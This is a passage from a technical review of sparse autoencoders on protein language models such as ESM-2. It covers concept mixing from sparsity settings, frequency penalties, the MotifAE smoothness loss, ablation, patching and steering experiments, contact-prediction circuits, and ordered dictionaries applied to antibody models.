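which is largest at $\theta \approx 13°$. The share of $f_2$ is then 0.24 times that of $f_1$, close to the ratio of about a quarter that Chanin and his co-authors found in the trained autoencoder.

In a protein, concept 1 could be membership of a family, which applies to every residue of its members, and concept 2 could be a motif that covers a fifth of each chain. The shared latent would fire at 0.97 along most of the chain and at 1.20 on the motif. It would look like a motif latent in a plot with a high cut-off and like a family latent in a plot without one.

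The latent in the second row fires no more often than it should, because concept 2 never occurs alone. In the third row, 7.5% of all vectors contain only concept 2, and the mixed latent can fire on those too, which raises its frequency from 25% to as much as 32.5%. A strong enough L1 penalty prevents these extra firings. In the third and fourth rows, an autoencoder with two latents learned both directions correctly, so the mixing came from having too few latents.

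In the first row, the constant offset $b$ absorbed 0.2 of $f_2$, the average strength of concept 2. A diffuse signal like B's, at 0.05 in 85.5% of all residues, has an average of 0.043, so an offset of that size would leave only 0.007 unexplained where the signal is present. The autoencoder could then reconstruct the signal almost as well without a latent for it. C's signal is present at under 1% of all residues, so the offset can hardly replace it.

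Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in a real text model by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and continuing training. If the old latents had been mixing in concepts that now had their own latents, their directions should shift along those of the new latents. They shifted more along those directions than along random ones. The shift was far larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In one case, a new latent fired on web code that loads style sheets, and the old latent that changed most along its direction fired on "rel", an attribute used mainly in such code.

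Several of the autoencoders that Adams and colleagues trained have 4,096 latents. That number alone does not show that they mix concepts to the same degree as Gemma autoencoders, since ESM-2 may represent more or fewer concepts than Gemma. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging, which can make latents look too diffuse. But it also encourages absorption, which makes latents fail to activate at some positions where their concept is present.

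### The wrong number of active latents

A similar mixture can form when the dictionary is large enough but the sparsity setting is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, work through a case with two concepts and two latents, where only one latent may fire at a time. Concept 1 occurs alone in 40% of vectors, both concepts occur together in another 40%, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%.

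If the first latent points exactly along $f_1$, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses all of $f_2$ in the second, for an average error of $0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. If it points along $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$, the errors are 0.308 and 0.077, and the average is

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154.$$

The wrong latent gives the better reconstruction.

Another experiment used autoencoders trained on five concepts, with an average of two present at once. The first concept tended to occur with each of the other four. The autoencoder learned all five directions when it had two active latents on average. When that average was 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts included part of the first concept's direction, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the first concept tended not to occur with the others, those four latents included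 a negative part of its direction instead.

In a larger model with 50 concepts and an average of 11 present, autoencoders were trained with 5, 11 and 18 active latents. Only the setting of 11 gave the right directions, though many latents were still correct at 18. At 5, every latent was a mixture of concepts, and the latents for common concepts were the worst affected. Raising the number from 2 to 11 during training did not fully correct the mixing.

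Reconstruction error would not have revealed the problem, because at 5 active latents the trained autoencoder had a lower error (2.73) than one built from the true concepts (4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions instead. This measure rises when many latents share a component, and in the toy model it was lowest when the number of active latents matched the true number. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it suggested roughly 200–250 active latents per token, while most public autoencoders they surveyed use fewer than 100.

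Protein autoencoders commonly set $k$ to 64 or fewer. It is unclear whether that is too low for ESM-2, and the cosine check could help to answer this because it needs no biological labels. Adams and colleagues found more family-specific latents at smaller $k$, but this does not settle the question, because a latent that mixed several concepts from one family would still pass their family test.

Setting $k$ too high can spread latents' activations more directly. If a residue's vector contains only 40 concepts and $k$ is 64, TopK lets 24 other latents fire there to reduce the remaining error. Latents used this way could fire faintly at a great many residues, as B does.

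A single setting can also make some latents fire too often and others too rarely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this in autoencoders for Gemma with an average of 750 active latents. They suspect the cause is that BatchTopK applies the same threshold to every latent, whereas JumpReLU learns one for each.

### Penalising frequent latents

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way to reduce the number of frequent latents through training. Their earlier JumpReLU autoencoders were trained with a penalty on the number of latents active at each token. Averaged over many tokens, that number is $\sum_j p_j$, where $p_j$ is the corpus density of latent $j$. Like TopK, the penalty controls only this total, not how often any single latent fires.

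They added a term that grows with the square of the density, which gives a penalty of the form

$$\sum_j \left( p_j + \frac{p_j^2}{p_0} \right).$$

The constant $p_0$ is the density at which the second term equals the first. With $p_0 = 0.1$, B's density of 85.5% makes its penalty about 9.6 times what it would be without the second term. For C, whose density is 0.95%, the factor is only about 1.1. The method therefore mainly affects latents that fire throughout the corpus, and has little effect on those that fire along whole chains but only in one small family.

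Smith and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2 9B with autoencoders of about 131,000 latents. It removed most of the very frequent latents and changed the rest of the distribution little. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU at the same average number of active latents, but still good compared with TopK.

The effect on interpretability is harder to judge. A plain average of the scores across latents showed no clear pattern. The team preferred to weight each latent's score by how often it fires, because a frequent latent that nobody can explain appears in far more texts than a rare one. With this weighting, the new penalty tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU, although another design scored highest when few latents were active.

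A higher score might not mean that the latents are closer to what the model represents. Under the penalty, splitting B into ten latents that each cover a tenth of its residues would cut its contribution from about 8.2 to 1.6 without explaining anything new. The team raised this possibility themselves. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a commenter added that frequent latents might be the axes of a multidimensional signal that is present almost everywhere. If so, breaking them up would take the dictionary further from the model. The team agreed that this was plausible. The subspace-removal experiment by Sun and colleagues strengthens the objection because it traced most dense latents in a related model to particular directions in that model's vectors.

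### Training neighbouring residues to agree

The penalty on frequency discourages wide firing across a corpus. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* works in the other direction and rewards latents for firing at neighbouring residues. It compares the full list of activations at residue $i$ with the lists at the next three residues:

$$D_{ij} = \lVert f(x_{i+j}) - f(x_i) \rVert_1, \qquad j = 1, 2, 3.$$

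It then takes a weighted average of the three differences, in which the smallest counts most, and averages the result along the chain:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{L-3}\sum_{i=1}^{L-3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} w_{ij} D_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{-D_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{-D_{im}}}.$$

The loss stays low if at least one of the next three residues is similar. The window covers three residues because many protein patterns skip positions. In a beta strand, for example, alternate residues face the same way.

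The smoothness loss can favour one long run over a few isolated activations, as the invented latents A and C show. If nothing else changes along the chain, two isolated activations of 0.9, as in A, add about 2.7 to the loss before the division by $L-3$. A single run of 285 residues at 0.9, as in C, adds about 1.5, because only the end of the run has dissimilar neighbours. The ordinary L1 penalty still applies to all 285 residues.

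MotifAE was trained on the last layer of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, with 40,960 latents and a weight of 0.4 on both the L1 penalty and the smoothness loss. A standard autoencoder was trained for comparison, with an L1 weight of 0.85. Both had about 46 active latents per residue and similar reconstruction errors, but MotifAE's activations more often formed clusters and unbroken runs. Two autoencoders can therefore describe ESM-2's vectors about equally well with different run lengths, so the vectors don't determine how long a latent's runs should be.

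| Test, using the best latent for each item | Standard autoencoder | MotifAE |
|---|---|---|
| Locating 270 known short motifs (median AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Same, in disordered regions | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Matching the effects of mutations at each residue in 177 experiments (median rank correlation) | 0.33 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the probability that a residue inside the motif has a higher activation than one outside it, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5.

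### Can trained-in coherence count as a finding?

MotifAE's loss favours long runs of activation, so those runs are not evidence that ESM-2 represents long patterns. A better match with laboratory data could be evidence, provided the test doesn't score runs higher just for being long.

The motif test gives higher scores to latents that fire across a whole motif. Simon and Zou's latent f/939 fires at one of the 23 residues in a Nudix box. Even if it fired at that one residue in every Nudix box and nowhere else, its AUROC would be only $(1 + 1/23)/2$, or 0.52. A latent that fired at all 23 residues and nowhere else would score 1, although it would identify the same boxes. Some of the gain from 0.80 to 0.88 may therefore come from filling in the rest of a motif that the standard autoencoder had already detected. Averaging the standard autoencoder's activations over neighbouring residues after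 training, then repeating the test, would show how much.

The mutation test has a similar problem. It includes only latents that are active in at least 30% of a protein's residues, and a loss that favours long runs probably produces more of these. With more candidates, the best match would tend to score higher by chance alone.

One result is harder to explain this way. A single MotifAE latent, f8824, had a median correlation of 0.36 across the experiments, slightly higher than the standard autoencoder achieved using the best latent for each experiment. The strength of this widespread latent carries information about which residues matter, even though the smoothness loss uses no mutation data.

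MotifAE's latents can also single out one residue within a run. Latent f13268 detects a motif at the end of certain signalling proteins, where another enzyme attaches a phosphate group to a tyrosine. It fires across the motif, but most strongly on that tyrosine. The smoothness loss doesn't determine where the peak falls, so the peak's position is better evidence about ESM-2 than the run's width is.

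### Random directions and random seeds

More basically, it is unclear how much an autoencoder's training contributes at all. Heap and colleagues randomised the text model and trained the autoencoder as usual. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the model intact and compared trained autoencoders with random baselines. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) reports that baselines with frozen random parts matched fully trained autoencoders on reconstruction, interpretability and two other kinds of test. In one of these, which edits the model's behaviour through the autoencoder's latents, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

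Those tests did not measure spread. For a protein model, the equivalent control would be to sort the latents of a frozen-random autoencoder into the activation classes of Adams and colleagues. If the mix of point, motif and whole-chain latents were the same as in a fully trained autoencoder, that mix would be weak evidence of what the autoencoder learned in training. Simon and Zou's shuffled-weight control cannot settle this, because they randomised ESM-2 and trained the autoencoder in full.

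Training also starts from random values, so a different seed gives a different dictionary. Noël cites Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that autoencoders trained on identical data with different seeds share only about 30% of their latents. TopK autoencoders depended on the seed more than ReLU ones.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the subspace spanned by frequent latents in a text model stays much the same from one seed to another, while the individual latents change. The signal in that subspace may therefore be a stable property of the model, even if the coverage of any one latent depends on how a particular training run divided the subspace. Coverage is more trustworthy for a latent that reappears with nearly the same direction under several seeds.

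Even when autoencoders share a seed, their corresponding latents can fire in different places. Noël trained six TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting values, changing one choice at a time, such as the learning rate, the order of the data or the value of $k$. For any two of the six, only 13.9% of latents had their highest activation at the same token. That is about four times the rate expected by chance, but still low for latents that started with the same direction.

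The number of tokens at which a typical latent fired also varied. On the same 384 sequences, the median ranged from 31 in one autoencoder to 367 in another. One of the six autoencoders used half the usual $k$, which halves its total number of activations. The rest of this twelvefold range must come from how each autoencoder divided its activations among its latents.

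## What do ablation and steering show about where a latent matters?

ESM-2 runs without the autoencoder, which researchers fit to its vectors afterwards, so a latent can fire at a residue where none of ESM-2's later layers use the information. To test whether later layers use it, researchers change the latent's activation and see how the model's output changes. Ablation sets the activation to zero, steering sets it to a chosen value, and patching replaces it with the value from a run on a different input.

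A unit's firing pattern can suggest the wrong role even when the model does use the unit. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied how two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a hidden residue when the segment around it occurs twice in the protein. Some neurons that fire more strongly inside the repeated segments have an inhibitory role, although their firing pattern might suggest that they help with the prediction. The prediction comes mainly from attention heads that look up the matching residue in the other copy. These are neurons, not SAE latents, but a plot of a latent's activations could mislead in the same way.

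### The effect of one latent at one position

Let $m(X)$ be a score for the model's output on the input $X$, and let $a_{r,t}$ be the activation of latent $r$ at position $t$. The effect of changing that activation to $a'_{r,t}$ is

$$E_{r,t} = m\big(X \mid a_{r,t} \leftarrow a'_{r,t}\big) - m(X).$$

For a small change, this is approximately

$$E_{r,t} \approx \big(a'_{r,t} - a_{r,t}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_{r,t}}.$$

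The first factor is the change in activation, and the second is how sensitive the output is to the latent at that position. A plot of activations doesn't show the second factor. In an invented example, latent C fires at 0.9 at 285 residues, but if the sensitivity is zero at 284 of them, its whole effect comes from one residue.

Ablating a latent at one position at a time can also miss its effect. Suppose a later layer gets the family signal by averaging C over its 285 active residues. Ablating C at one residue would remove only 0.35% of the signal (1/285), which would be hard to detect, while ablating it at all 285 would remove the signal completely. A fair test of a diffuse latent therefore needs both kinds of ablation.

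Other parts of the vector can also make up for a missing latent. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested text-model latents that respond to a single word and its variants. Ablating these latents significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 layers tested. But with LlamaScope, a public set of autoencoders, the word stayed within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time.

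### Contact prediction in two proteins

In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) measured effects at every position in two proteins. They used the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and the autoencoders that Adams and colleagues had trained on eight of its layers.

A contact is a pair of residues that are close together in the folded protein, and an add-on to ESM-2 gives a probability of contact for each pair. The contact prediction task comes from *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024) and uses two segments, each a helix or a strand, that touch in the fold but are more than 100 residues apart in the chain. Much of the sequence around them is hidden at first. As the researcher reveals residues on either side of the segments, the predicted contacts stay near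 random and then suddenly become almost correct.

If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the residues of the two segments, the score is

$$m(X) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R_1}\sum_{j \in R_2} P(\text{contact}_{ij} \mid X)}{\sum_{i \in R_1}\sum_{j \in R_2} P(\text{contact}_{ij} \mid X_{\text{full}})},$$

where $X_{\text{full}}$ is the sequence with nothing hidden. In MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, revealing two more residues raises the score from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, a yeast enzyme that acts on DNA, revealing four more raises it from 0.06 to 0.86.

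Nainani and colleagues call the input with the extra residues "clean" and the other "corrupted". For each latent at each position, they estimated how far the clean score would fall if the latent took its corrupted value there. There were more than ten million pairs of latent and position, too many to run the model once for each, so they used gradients, as in the approximation above. They then ranked the pairs and looked for the smallest set that kept at least 70% of the clean score when every other pair took its corrupted value. This took 2,401 pairs for MetXA and 1,801 for TOP2, or 0.022% and 0.015% of the total.

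Those percentages are so small partly because TopK leaves about 98% of pairs at zero in any run. The two sets still make up only roughly 1.4% and 1.0% of the active pairs, so ESM-2 can do most of this task without the clean values of nearly all its active latents.

Patching can detect only latents whose activation differs between the two inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies a text model, notes that a latent with the same activation in both inputs gets a score of zero. If a latent like C fired at 0.9 along the whole chain in both inputs, patching would show no effect, even if contact prediction depended on it. Setting the latent to zero would show whether it did. Patching may therefore be least informative about diffuse latents that stay on in both inputs.

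The sets also leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Nainani and colleagues add this remainder, called the error term, back into ESM-2's vectors so that the model runs normally. In layer 8 of TOP2, the score was still 0.59 when every latent took its corrupted value. This met the 70% threshold without any latents, so they did not analyse that layer.

### From short motifs to domains

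Thousands of pairs are too many to inspect by hand. Nainani and colleagues therefore repeated the search one layer at a time, leaving the other layers alone, and looked at the 20 proteins that most activated each latent they found. They recognised latents for short motifs in layer 4 and for domains or protein families in layers 8 to 16.

| Protein and layer | Score with the error term alone | Pairs in the smallest set | Pairs with a label | Effect of ablating the labelled pairs |
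|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA, layer 4 | 0.03 | 30 | 10 motif | 35% |
| MetXA, layer 8 | 0.26 | 11 | 5 domain | 47% |
| MetXA, layer 12 | 0.16 | 50 | 8 domain | 38% |
| TOP2, layer 4 | 0.33 | 29 | 13 motif | 19% |
| TOP2, layer 12 | 0.10 | 18 | 5 domain | 31% |
| TOP2, layer 16 | 0.11 | 25 | 6 domain | 16% |

The last column gives the drop in score as a share of the gap between the error-only score and the 70% threshold. In every layer, fewer than half the pairs are labelled, so the account of motifs and domains covers only part of what the prediction relies on.

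One of the motif latents, number 3788, fires two residues before an isoleucine. In MetXA it fires at residue 131, but only once residue 133, an isoleucine, is revealed. This explains how revealing a single residue can switch on a latent at another. It is harder to explain why domain latents far from the revealed residues also become more active. Nainani and colleagues proposed that the motif latents control them, and tested this with a procedure called path patching:

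1. In a clean run, set a motif latent to its corrupted value and record the activation that a later domain latent then takes.
2. In a new clean run, change only the domain latent, setting it to the recorded value.
3. Measure the change in the contact score.

The motif latent has its normal value in the second run, so any change must have come through the domain latent. In MetXA, several motif latents influenced the score through a latent for the alpha/beta-hydrolase fold, which MetXA has. The two strongest links between labelled latents ran from motif latents to a layer-8 latent for transketolases, a different group of enzymes, and that latent influenced the hydrolase latent. In TOP2, at least six motif latents fed into a single latent for its ATPase domain.

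Nainani and colleagues describe the motif latents as gating the domain latents. Path patching supports a dependence between them, but "gating" suggests an on-off switch, and many of the links are modest. For example, the link from latent 3788 to the hydrolase latent ranks 152nd out of 1,580 in MetXA.

The domain labels mostly held up in a wider test. For 23 latents with a proposed domain, Nainani and colleagues compared activations in proteins with and without that domain, matching the two groups for length. For 18 of the 23, the AUROC was at least 0.95, meaning that the protein with the domain scored higher in at least 95% of pairs. Each protein's score was the latent's mean activation over the top 1% of its residues. This is three residues in a 300-residue protein, so a high AUROC can occur with either a localised or a diffuse pattern.

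A latent can also contribute to a prediction in a protein outside its main family, so its firing there is not necessarily noise. In layer 12 of ESM-2, for the protein MetXA, ablating the latents for MetXA's own fold removed 8% of the gap, while ablating those labelled with other families removed 29%. One latent in the second group detects WD40 domains with an AUROC of 0.997, although MetXA has no such domain. Nainani and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 cross-checks related folds. Alternatively, the labels may be too narrow for latents that respond to something several families share.

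### Domain latents that matter at one or two residues

For the contact task, most domain latents matter at a single position, even though a domain can span hundreds of residues. Nainani and colleagues list 18 domain latents in the two proteins. In the layer-by-layer sets, 14 of these appear at only one residue, three appear at two residues, including the hydrolase latent in layer 12, and one appears at three. Most of the domain latents in MetXA matter at the same residue, 181, and all of those listed in TOP2 matter at residue 201.

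The task partly explains this pattern, because the score covers only contacts between two short segments, and residue 181 is at the centre of one of them. With a different pair of segments, different residues might matter for the same latents. The result therefore shows only that this prediction depends on the hydrolase latent at very few positions, not that the latent has one special residue in MetXA.

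Ranking pairs by their individual effects could also favour latents whose influence is concentrated, since a signal averaged over many residues has a tiny effect at each. But 11 to 50 pairs were enough to keep 70% of the score with everything else in the layer corrupted. Such small sets should have failed if the task relied mainly on signals spread along the chain. The remaining 30% of the score could still depend on such signals.

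Two proteins are limited evidence for a general claim, and Nainani and colleagues did not choose them at random. The original task covered 266 proteins and used a larger version of ESM-2, and they picked two that also showed the sudden jump in the 650-million-parameter version. Proteins whose contacts emerge gradually might depend on more positions.

Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) studied many more proteins in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, using the smallest ESM-2 model. They replaced part of each layer with sparse latents that can also write to later layers, then looked for the latents needed to recognise a protein family. On average, about 150 latents, or 0.8% of the total, reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.92 for the original model. For predicting the effects of mutations in 12 laboratory datasets, about 167 latents kept 74% of the original performance.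 The search stopped once it had recovered 70% of ESM-2's performance, or as much as all the latents together could, so these results partly reflect the stopping rule. The results suggest that small sets of latents suffice for a wider range of proteins and tasks. But each set includes its latents at every position where they fire, so the results don't show whether a latent matters at one residue or at 300.

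### Choosing where to measure

Most ablation studies report a single effect for each latent, usually measured at the position where it fires most strongly. Noël points out that this position depends on the autoencoder. Two autoencoders for the same model can have nearly identical latents that peak at different tokens, so comparing the latents' effects also means comparing different positions in the text.

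In Google's published Gemma Scope autoencoders, a typical latent was active at 103 positions across all 384 sequences, so there were many candidates for its top position. The six autoencoders that Noël trained from the same starting values agreed on the top position for only 13.9% of latents. Agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536, because more text added more candidates. The Gemma Scope autoencoders, trained on far more data, agreed on 30–48% of matched latents, depending on the pair.

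Noël ablated latents in the six autoencoders with shared starting values and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. The effects of particular latents differed between autoencoders, mostly because the autoencoders were tested at different positions. These differences accounted for 7.6% of the variance in the results when each autoencoder was tested at its own top positions, but about zero when all six used the same positions for the same latents. For Gemma 3 1B, the share fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under a different rule for choosing the shared positions.

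This comparison included only latents that fire at a common position in all six autoencoders, which excluded nearly half the latents for Gemma 2 and about two-thirds for Gemma 3. The excluded latents were less consistent in where they fired, so the problem is probably worse for latents in general.

The largest share of the variance, 67.4%, came from differences in the size of the effect between positions for the same latent in the same autoencoder. Activation strength, activation rank and position in the text together explained only 0.5% of these differences. Among fairly strong activations, then, the strongest is a poor guide to where the latent matters most. Noël measured at most six positions per latent, all with fairly strong activations, so faint activations could still have smaller effects.

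Comparisons also need to account for the size of the change. Ablating a latent whose decoder direction has length 1 moves the vector by a distance equal to the latent's activation. Ablating C at one residue therefore moves the vector 18 times as far as ablating B. In one of Noël's comparisons, dividing each effect by the size of the change reversed the result.

These experiments used text models, but the choice of position could matter even more for a diffuse protein latent. In the invented example, A is active at 200 positions in the 10,000 proteins, and C at 28,500. A single measurement at C's peak would sample only one of C's positions, and the peak would probably be in a different place in a second autoencoder. Only one of the five published studies that Noël checked stated the position where it measured its effects.

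### Steering at one residue, effects at another

A latent can also affect the prediction at a position where it does not fire. Simon and Zou showed this with three latents that fire on the glycine at every third position of collagen-like regions. They gave the smallest ESM-2 the sequence methionine, glycine, two prolines, a hidden residue and two more prolines. They then set the three latents to higher and higher values at the glycine only.

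Steering raised the probability of glycine at the hidden residue three positions later, as expected from the repeating pattern, and also at the steered position. In a longer sequence with several hidden residues, the effect continued from one repeat to the next and faded around the fifth.

For comparison, Simon and Zou steered latents that fire on glycines in general. Steering these raised the probability of glycine only at the steered positions, and had no effect or a slightly negative one at the hidden residue. In a sequence with a single glycine, both kinds of latent could produce the same activation plot, with one tall bar at that residue. Only the effects of steering on residues further along the chain show whether a latent means "this is a glycine" or "this is a glycine in a repeat".

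The experiment covers only a few short sequences, and the steering went up to twice the highest activation seen in real proteins. It therefore shows that ESM-2 can use these latents to continue a pattern, but not how much it relies on them in natural collagen. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* reports that steering an antibody model can fail even when a latent matches its concept well.

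Ablation can map these remote effects too. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) ablated latents in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells whose input positions are genes. For each of 50 latents with a clear biological label, the study set the activation to zero and compared the disruption at genes that match the label with the disruption at all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and for 12% of the latents it was above 10. So the typical latent mattered most at the genes that match its label, but it also had a considerable effect at other genes.

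### Mutations that silence a latent

Mutations that lower a concept latent's activation at more positions tend to cause a greater loss of function in laboratory measurements. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* found this link without using any laboratory data to train the autoencoders or match the latents to annotations. In five kinase datasets, the positions where activation fell were concentrated in subdomain IX, a region where damage is known to impair the enzyme.

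One mutation can turn off a latent at many positions because ESM-2's vector at each residue depends on the whole sequence. *RipplePLM* (2026) compared ESM-2's final vectors before and after single mutations and found changes well beyond the mutated residue. The changes varied with distance on the map of predicted contacts, so a mutation can change the vectors at residues that are far away in the chain but close in the fold.

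The number of silenced positions also depends on how many positions the latent was active at before the mutation. A mutation can silence latent A at no more than two residues, but latent C at up to 285. Unless researchers divide the count by the number of positions where the latent was active, diffuse latents will dominate it.

The link with lost function is a correlation, and it may arise because a drastic mutation disturbs ESM-2's vectors all along the chain and lowers many latents at once, including ones unrelated to the protein's function. Counting silenced positions for unrelated latents would test this. If those counts predicted the loss of function just as well, the concept latents would add nothing beyond a general measure of disturbance. The concentration in subdomain IX is some evidence against this explanation, at least for kinases.

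Despite the correlation, ESM-2 may use the latent at only some of the positions where the mutation silences it. In the contact task, domain latents mattered at only one to three residues. A mutation that silenced such a latent at 100 residues might change the prediction through just one of them, and the lost activation at the other 99 would only show how far the mutation's effect had spread. Researchers could test this by restoring the latent's original activation in the mutated protein, one position at a time and then everywhere, to see which positions bring back the original prediction.

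## Does a diffuse latent stand for a more abstract concept?

People who call a latent "abstract" may mean any of three things. Its concept may be a fact about the whole sequence, such as a protein's family. It may be general, applying across many different sequences. Or it may be remote from the tokens, so that the amino acid or word at a position does not reveal it, as with the topic of a paragraph.

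None of these depends by definition on how far a latent spreads:

| Meaning of "abstract" | Localised pattern that fits | Diffuse pattern that does not |
|---|---|---|
| fact about the whole sequence | invented latent A, which identifies a family from two residues | a latent for helical residues, in a protein that is almost all helix |
| general | a tryptophan latent, which fires at about three residues in most proteins | invented latent C, which fires in one family only |
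| remote from the tokens | f/939, which fires at one glutamate because of the residues around it | a proline latent, in a chain that is almost all proline |

Spread and abstraction could still tend to go together in trained autoencoders, and the answer may differ between the three meanings.

### Why one might expect a link

A fact about the whole sequence, such as a protein's family or an article's topic, can help a model at almost every position. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a sentence about photosynthesis, where a latent for plant biology should be active throughout and a latent for plural nouns should fire only on words such as "plants".

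A whole-sequence fact produces a diffuse latent only if the model stores the fact at most positions, in roughly the same direction of its vector space, and the autoencoder gives that direction its own latent. The best solution in the earlier three-segment example had no such latent.

Even where all this holds, it shows only that an abstract concept would produce a diffuse pattern. For a diffuse pattern to be a sign of an abstract concept, few other things can produce one. One reason to doubt this is that ESM-2's latents that activate over long stretches are most common in the early layers, where one would expect the least abstract information.

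### Gene identity at three residues

The most direct evidence comes from antibodies. An antibody has heavy and light chains, and each chain has three loops that do most of the binding. The third loop of the heavy chain is called CDRH3. The J gene encodes the J region at the end of the heavy chain's variable part. Humans have six heavy-chain J genes, IGHJ1 to IGHJ6, and a label such as "uses IGHJ4" applies to the whole sequence.

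*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* examined p-IgGen, a 17-million-parameter model that generates antibody sequences from left to right. For one test antibody, the study plotted the activations of the TopK latent and the neuron that correlated best with the CDRH3 loop. The latent fired on the residues of the loop, while the neuron was active all along the chain with no recognisable pattern.

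The study suggests that the neuron responds to several unrelated features at once. Its diffuse pattern therefore doesn't show that it stands for a more abstract concept than the latent, since both are the best match for the same loop. Together, the neurons still contain the information about the loops. A simple classifier could tell which loop, if any, a residue belongs to with an accuracy of 0.98 from all the neurons and 0.99 from the latents.

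Within the J region, the three TopK latents that best matched IGHJ4 fired mainly at IMGT positions 120, 119 and 117. (IMGT numbering gives matching residues in different antibodies the same number.) The tyrosine at position 117 is unique to IGHJ4. But positions 119 and 120 have the same amino acids in every human J gene, so the latents that fire there must be responding to the residues before them. Each of these two latents therefore fires at about one position, even though its concept applies to the whole sequence and can't be identified from the amino acid at that position alone.

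The match with IGHJ4 was moderate. The best of the three latents had an F1 of 0.752, while a rule that labelled every antibody IGHJ4 would score 0.513, because about a third of the test antibodies use that gene. Latents in earlier layers scored higher, up to 0.949.

### Dictionaries that learn coarse structure first

The study then tried an Ordered SAE, which builds on an earlier design called the Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to stop general latents from disappearing as the dictionary grows. They choose several dictionary sizes $m$ and require the first $m$ latents to rebuild the vector without help from the rest:

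$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i^{(m)} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_i^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. A further term, omitted here, revives latents that never fire.

This changes the outcome for the three-segment domain, where the vector in segment $j$ is $d + s_j$. Suppose the two sizes are one latent and four latents, with no sparsity penalty. If the broad latent for $d$ comes first, the error is 1 with one latent and 0 with four, for a total of 1. If a narrow latent comes first, it is inactive in the other two segments, so the error averages $(0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.33$ with one latent and is 0 with four, for a total of 1.33. The broad latent, which fires along the whole domain, now gives the lower total error.

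Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using latents for the first letter of a word. Absorption occurs when a latent fails to fire where it should and a more specific latent fires instead. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72%.

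The general latents that this design preserves need not be diffuse. A latent for punctuation is more general than one for commas, but it still fires on single tokens. In a small model trained on children's stories, one general latent that tended to break up in larger dictionaries fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily", which are scattered through a text.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, go further and count the reconstruction error at every possible dictionary size:

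$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i^{(\ell)} \rVert_2^2.$$

In the antibody study's version, the weights $p(\ell)$ fall as $\ell$ grows, so the earliest latents are under the most pressure. The study describes the resulting order as running from the most "abstract" elements to fine details. Wang and colleagues' theorem instead orders concepts, under ideal conditions, by how many samples contain them. An early latent is then frequent and possibly general, but it need not be remote from the tokens or apply to whole sequences.

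Because the loss counts squared error, the strength of a latent should matter too. As a rough guide, one can add up the squared activations of the invented latents over all 10,000 proteins, treating their scaled activations as the model's own units:

| Invented latent | Active positions | Squared activation at each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 28,500 | 0.81 | 23,085 |
| B | 2,565,000 | 0.0025 | 6,413 |
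| A | 200 | 0.81 | 162 |

An Ordered SAE would tend to put C early and A late, although both identify the same family equally well. A latent's position in the dictionary therefore partly reflects how spread out its activations are, so we learn little about early latents' concepts from finding that they are diffuse.

### Steering the J gene

The antibody study steered p-IgGen by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the model's vectors as the model generated 1,000 new antibodies. It then counted how many used IGHJ4, and repeated the process with different multiples.

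| | TopK autoencoder | Ordered autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per coordinate of the model's vector | 32 | 8 |
| Antibodies in the training set | about 1.8 million | 100,000 |
| Active latents per residue | exactly 32 | 32 on average |
| Choice of latents to steer | best match with IGHJ4 | link with IGHJ4, among the first 50 latents |
| Where these latents fire | mainly positions 117, 119 and 120 | scattered over the aligned positions |
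| Share of IGHJ4 under stronger steering | no consistent change | rises with latent 12, falls with latent 49 |

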